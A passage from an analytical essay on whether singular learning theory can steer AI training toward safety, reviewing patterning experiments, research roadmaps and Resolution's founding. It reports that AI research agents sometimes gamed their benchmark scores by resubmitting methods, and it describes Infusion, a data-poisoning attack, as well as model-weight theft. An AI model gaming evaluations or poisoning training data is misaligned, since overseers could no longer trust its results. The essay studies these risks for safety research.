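Some of SLT's main proponents don't expect it to supply the target. Murfet and Hoogland are among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In their announcement, the founders write that SLT might provide the "knobs" (when and how to intervene in training) but not the settings (what the model's behaviour should be). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right.

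This division of labour is sensible, and each side needs the other. The founders point out that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe outcomes, and a theory of learning might show which outcomes are reachable. But dividing the work this way makes the safety case for SLT depend on another unsolved problem. If the judges in a debate consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer, better control over training will make the model give that answer more reliably.

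The division also lowers the standard that SLT has to meet. It would be enough to show that measurements of the loss geometry help developers act on a trustworthy signal about behaviour with less data, fewer side effects or better results on new inputs. Developers could test this now, using failures they already know how to measure.

### Failures that developers can already measure

Those failures are less useful targets because simpler methods already work on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They proposed methods, trained the model with each one for about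 half an hour, and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and an automatic check rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded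 the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring found cheating.

These results set a demanding standard for patterning. About 150 half-hour training runs take 75 processor-hours, not counting the agents or the evaluations. Measuring susceptibilities for the reward model took about 2,000 hours on newer processors. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, the agents' methods improved results on benchmarks they weren't aimed at, whereas patterning lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Chen and colleagues also found that optimising for a single benchmark didn't generalise, which suggests patterning should take its target from several benchmarks with different origins. The fairest test would be to run patterning on the same ten failures under the same rules.

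The study also shows that deception and power-seeking have benchmarks. The deception benchmarks test whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. That failure is worth reducing, but it's not the same as a model hiding its intentions from the people testing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on tasks that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is aligned. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger.

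So SLT may still be needed for the hardest cases, despite the success of empirical methods. But that success means SLT has to contribute something beyond benchmark scores, and the internal constraints and signatures that might do this are still proposals.

### The same steering can serve capabilities

Nothing in the patterning equation restricts it to safety. A developer could replace the RM-Bench losses with losses on a mathematics or programming benchmark and calculate weights that should make a model better at that subject. Most ways of making models more capable work by shaping the training data, as do most modern alignment techniques, according to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by several SLT researchers.

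The specification problem makes a method that needs a measurable target easier to use for capabilities than for the safety properties that are hardest to measure. Mathematics and programming have plenty of tests with clear right answers, while honesty under adversarial conditions has few. Attackers can also choose measurable targets. Wang and colleagues describe Infusion, a method that runs influence functions in reverse, much as patterning does with susceptibilities. It edits a small fraction of the training documents to change the trained model's behaviour in a way the attacker has chosen.

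It is unclear how much patterning would speed up capabilities. Developers already have other ways to select training data, including ones based on influence estimates, and patterning takes a lot of computation. If it remains slower and no better than these methods, it will add little to capabilities, but also little to safety for properties that benchmarks measure. Patterning would favor safety more if internal constraints worked for properties that no benchmark captures, because capabilities research needs such constraints less. Resolution plans to publish its work by default, subject to a dual-use review, but its announcement gives no criteria for what to withhold.

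## Proponents' roadmaps and the decisions taken so far

Researchers who want to use SLT for safety have published several plans since 2023, some with deadlines. Later work has met some of these aims but not others. A separate question is whether SLT has changed any decision made by those who train or release models.

### 2023: phase transitions

Timaeus launched in October 2023 with a core team of three and a $142,000 grant raised through Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding. Hoogland was its director, and Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, had set the research agenda. The founders thought that many important structures in a network might form in phase transitions. They hoped that locating and understanding these transitions would lead to evaluation tools that "prevent the development of dangerous capabilities, values, and behaviors". They called these tools "understanding-based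 evals", presumably because ordinary evaluations test only what a model does.

The founders also published the strongest objection they knew of, which was that nobody could yet say how common phase transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment. A reader asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur outside toy models. A project member replied by distinguishing two meanings of the term. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps from one solution to another as data accumulate. In a dynamical transition, SGD stays for a while near one point where the slope of the loss is zero, then moves to another. A Bayesian transition can lie behind a dynamical one only if the later solution, which has the lower loss, also has the higher learning coefficient. Researchers can check this by estimating the coefficient of each solution. The project member was fairly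 confident that such transitions existed in larger networks, but said that nobody had established it.

Later measurements only partly fit this account. The LLC rose at some transitions, as the account requires, but fell at others, such as when the modular-addition network began to generalise. If the later solution has a lower LLC and a loss that is no higher, the free energy formula favours it however much data there is, so the formula doesn't explain why training reaches the earlier one first. The order may instead depend on the path that SGD takes through parameter space.

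The same project member said the programme could fail if the big transitions were easy to see without SLT, while the ones that matter for alignment were so small that finding them would take a lot of computation or much more sophisticated ideas. Nothing since then has ruled this out. SLT researchers have studied the formation of induction heads closely, but others had already found that transition by simpler means. The attention-head measurements detected smaller changes in a model with about three million parameters, but none had an obvious bearing on safety.

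### Deadlines for 2025

By February 2025, the team had grown to eight people and had about $2.5 million for the year. In a review of its work, Timaeus (2025) reported that it had verified basic predictions of SLT in small networks and resolved its main concerns about scale. A few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements, even for models with billions of parameters. The team had also made the results less sensitive to the sampler's settings by borrowing techniques from optimisers that adapt the step size to each weight.

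Ji and colleagues later showed, using plain SGLD on Pythia-1B, that consistent measurements can still be misleading. Timaeus's claim is about an adaptive sampler, which needs the same check that its samples stay close to the trained model.

Timaeus had also begun two projects with AISI and planned to finish both by April 2025. One, called singular psychometrics, was a study of whether SLT could distinguish a model that had passed a test by memorising answers from one that had learned something general. This could affect a release decision, because a developer should trust a good safety score less if the model had memorised similar questions.

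The LLC alone would probably not show whether a model had memorised answers or learned a general method. In the regression models of Carroll and colleagues, memorisation had a lower LLC than the general method for small sets of rules and a higher one for large sets. A developer would therefore need to know how much there was to memorise before drawing any conclusion from a low LLC. Singular psychometrics would also have to do better than the simpler method of rewriting the test questions and seeing whether the score falls.

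The other project concerned the theft of a model's weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one gigabyte a day, a thief who could compress the model that far would need 50 days instead of 200. Timaeus and AISI wanted to know whether SLT sets a theoretical limit on compression, which the developer could use to work out how strict the cap had to be.

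Rounding the weights shows how far one method compresses a model, but a thief might have a better method. The developer would therefore want a limit that applies to every method, which theory could provide and testing can't. The 2025 compression study by Urdshals and colleagues supplied part of the mathematics, but its absolute estimates were far too low to serve as a limit.

The most ambitious target was to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models" within six to twelve months, or by February 2026 at the latest. Timaeus also planned to extend its methods to models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. The closest published result, the reward-model experiment of 2026, covered only an open model with 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't train a language model on the new scores.

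One longer-term aim made faster progress. Timaeus expected the theory to take two years or more to inform new alignment techniques, such as new ways of choosing the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses reward models. The reward-model experiment, a first attempt at this, appeared within two years. The review had also listed projects on predicting how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and hidden triggers. These would have addressed Murfet's question about whether good behaviour is deep or shallow, but the patterning experiments dealt with circuits, bracket rules and style bias instead.

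### The chain from data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper that several SLT researchers published the same month, explains the reasoning behind these aims most fully. According to the paper, patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and the course of training determines which algorithms the network learns and therefore how it behaves on new inputs.

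In the parentheses experiment, for example, the gap in the training data allowed low-loss solutions for both rules. Each training run moved towards one of these solutions, and the rule the finished network had learned determined its answers on the excluded strings.

The researchers have two goals, which they call reading and writing. Reading means inferring a network's algorithms from the geometry of its loss, and writing means patterning. In practice, writing has not always depended on reading. In the reward-model experiment, the researchers derived data weights directly from benchmark losses, without identifying any algorithm inside the network. This made the method usable on a large model, but they could check the result only by testing the model's behaviour.

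The position paper also argues that a perfect specification would not be enough. Suppose developers write thousands of pages of rules and examples under which exactly the behaviour they want has the lowest possible loss. A simpler policy may comply with nearly all the examples and have a much lower learning coefficient, so training on limited data may settle on it instead. The researchers add that developers often prune or round a network's weights before release, which trades accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

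This argument gives developers a reason to care about how data shape a network, but the position paper offers it as a possible mechanism and doesn't show it happening in a deployed model. The argument also concerns a preference in the posterior, and developers would have to measure both policies to tell how much more data they need.

One objection the researchers consider is that developers have come this far by trial and error and may be able to continue that way. They reply with the histories of steam engines and nuclear power. The first is weak support, for the reasons already given, but the second is a better example. Physicists understood the chain reaction before they built the first reactor, and they used the theory to control it. But they could do this because the theory already made precise predictions about reactors. SLT doesn't yet make comparably precise predictions about the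 networks developers train.

The other objection is that understanding networks well enough may be impossible, in which case the effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. The researchers accept that this is quite plausible. They cite progress in interpretability as evidence that at least some understanding is possible, but leave open whether it will be enough for safety.

Reinforcement learning turns the chain into a loop, because the model's actions affect its own training data. So a weight calculated for one batch of experience could be wrong for the next, and the researchers say any theory of alignment will have to account for this.

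A series of posts that began in July 2025 presented the same programme to people working on AI safety. Three more instalments were planned, on interpretability, alignment and present-day safety. The papers on susceptibilities and patterning have since covered some of these topics.

### A larger organisation

In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from AISI's alignment team in a new nonprofit, Sequent. Two weeks later the nonprofit changed its name to Resolution, because a formal verification startup had taken the name Sequent about a month before the launch. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, the construction mathematicians use to compute exact learning coefficients.

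Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at AISI, leads the organisation's research. The founders include Murfet, who had given up a tenured position to work on SLT for alignment, as well as Hoogland and several colleagues from both groups. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, divided among research directors who will have a good deal of independence.

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders of Resolution want principled reasons to expect that its good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks, but they hope to prove guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They also hope that a better understanding of deep learning will improve alignment in the near term, for example through changes to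 post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training on text. SLT is least developed for post-training, since researchers have mostly applied it to earlier stages.

The founders write that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has affected "how deep learning works at frontier scale". Timaeus was one of those nonprofits, so its hopes for frontier models in 2025 had apparently not been fulfilled by June 2026. The founders attribute the difficulty largely to size, arguing that small nonprofits struggle to do the necessary engineering and that the largest gains from automated research will probably come from combining ideas that separate groups are now developing. But a shortage of useful results would also explain the record, and a larger budget would not necessarily fix that.

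Money is no longer the obvious constraint. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is Resolution's only initial backer, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. The total is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025, but it covers more than one year and SLT is only one part of the research. Resolution had nearly 30 staff by the time Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* carried an advertisement for a head of operations.

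Resolution will spend some of the money on computing for small and medium-sized experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs, so it can't apply SLT to a frontier model on its own. It will have to persuade a developer to use a result, or to give its researchers access to the developer's models and training runs. The founders considered working inside an AI company, which would have solved this problem, but chose to stay independent. They wanted to pursue approaches that the companies neglect, and to be free to speak out if they found only obstacles.

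Resolution plans to publish by default, which is also a change. In 2023, a member of Timaeus told a reader that Timaeus did not publish by default and decided project by project. Publishing makes it easier for developers to adopt a safety method, but it also gives everyone access to methods that could improve capabilities.

### What Irving expects of learning theory

Reed interviewed Irving on 29 June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Irving described learning theory as one of six initial research areas. The others were scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the study of personas, which are clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing. Irving guessed that some combination of personas, scalable oversight and an understanding of learning dynamics will work. Resolution doesn't need every area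 to succeed.

Irving hopes the research will produce advice for developers. Researchers would identify an obstacle to a training method, then use a proof in a simplified setting or a small experiment to show that one algorithm fails because of it and another doesn't. Developers would then try the better algorithm in their own systems, where many details that Resolution can't see might affect the outcome. Evidence that a method fails would also count as a success, because it could persuade developers to take more care or slow down.

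Irving also described a possible experiment on when to intervene. Researchers would train a small model whose training could go in different directions at certain points, and save perhaps a thousand checkpoints along the branches. They could then use the checkpoints to try different algorithms and look for a test that shows when training is about to branch, so that developers would know where to concentrate their efforts. Mapping every outcome could take a lot of training, because ten two-way branch points in a row would lead to 1,024 endpoints, although Irving expects some branches might rejoin.

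The stage boundaries found with the LLC may mark changes that all runs share rather than branch points. In the experiments of Hoogland and colleagues, all five runs of the two-layer language model went through the same first four stages. The parentheses task would be a better place to start, because models trained on the same data learned different rules. Researchers could identify when the runs diverge, then check whether the divergence appears in the LLC before it appears in accuracy on the excluded strings. That would directly test whether developers can use SLT to decide when to intervene.

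Such a test would compete with the usual response to a safety failure, which according to Irving is to change the algorithm or the data. Around 2022, when Irving was at DeepMind, a team there trained a model called Sparrow to avoid racist statements while answering factual questions. When the team later trained it to write poetry as well, it would write viciously racist poems. Changing the algorithm or the data works when the developer can see the failure and has time to correct it. A theory of learning would be more useful if it could predict, before anyone asked for a poem, that training Sparrow to avoid racism in factual answers would not carry over to poetry.

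There may be little time to develop a safety intervention from SLT. In the scenario Irving considers most likely, superintelligence arrives within two to three years, while SLT researchers took more than two years from the launch of Timaeus to the reward-model experiment. Resolution hopes to work faster by automating research, because it expects AI systems to be especially good at work whose results they can check, such as proofs. Choosing the right definitions is harder to automate, and many of the open problems in applying SLT require it, such as deciding what to measure for a property like honesty.

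### Decisions about models and about research

Some researchers have already acted on SLT measurements. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose new training strings. Wang and colleagues reweighted tens of thousands of preference pairs, then reset the weights of 2,112 pairs after finding that those weights had done harm. These were interventions, since the researchers would not have made the changes without the measurements. But the purpose was to test the method, not to decide what to release to the public.

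Most of the other decisions concern money and staff. AISI included the LLC in its research questions and worked with Timaeus on two projects. Researchers left a government institute and a university to work on the programme full time. Coefficient Giving made a very large grant to an organisation that is pursuing SLT as one of several approaches. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created for independent alignment research. The grant supports the fund as a whole and does not reflect a judgement on SLT.

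These decisions show that well-informed people consider the research worth pursuing. They are weak evidence that it works, because if success would be valuable enough, a funder can reasonably support a project that will probably fail. Resolution's founders write that all of their bets could fail.

There is less evidence about developers' use of SLT. A company could be using LLC estimates or susceptibilities without publicising it. The proponents would have good reason to mention any such use they knew about, but Resolution's launch and funding announcements don't mention any, and the advertisement for a head of operations lists stronger partnerships with frontier companies as work still to be done.

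The table lists six decisions that SLT might inform. "None reported" means that neither the studies that produced the evidence nor the proponents' announcements describe a developer acting on that evidence.

| Decision | Who proposed it | Strongest evidence | Action by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | AISI, as a research question | An LLC boundary came just before a regression model began to do worse on large inputs, but the loss showed the same boundary | None reported |
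| Timing a change to training | AISI, Murfet, Hoogland and their co-founders | The LLC of an attention head peaked at about the time the head began to contribute, which gave no advance warning | None reported |
| Weighting training data | Wang and Murfet | Reweighting narrowed a reward model's gap between Easy and Hard comparisons from 45 points to 17, with no gain in overall accuracy | None reported; researchers retrained open models |
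| Diagnosing faulty data | Wang and colleagues | Resetting 2,112 pairs reduced the fall in accuracy on Easy benign requests from 44.1 points to 13.3 | None reported; researchers corrected their own intervention |
| Choosing environments | Elliott and colleagues | The LLC rose as a simulated mouse moved from simpler policies to better ones, but nobody has used patterning to choose its episodes | None reported |
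| Withholding a release | Murfet, if good behaviour proves shallow | No demonstrated measurement of how deep good behaviour goes | None reported |
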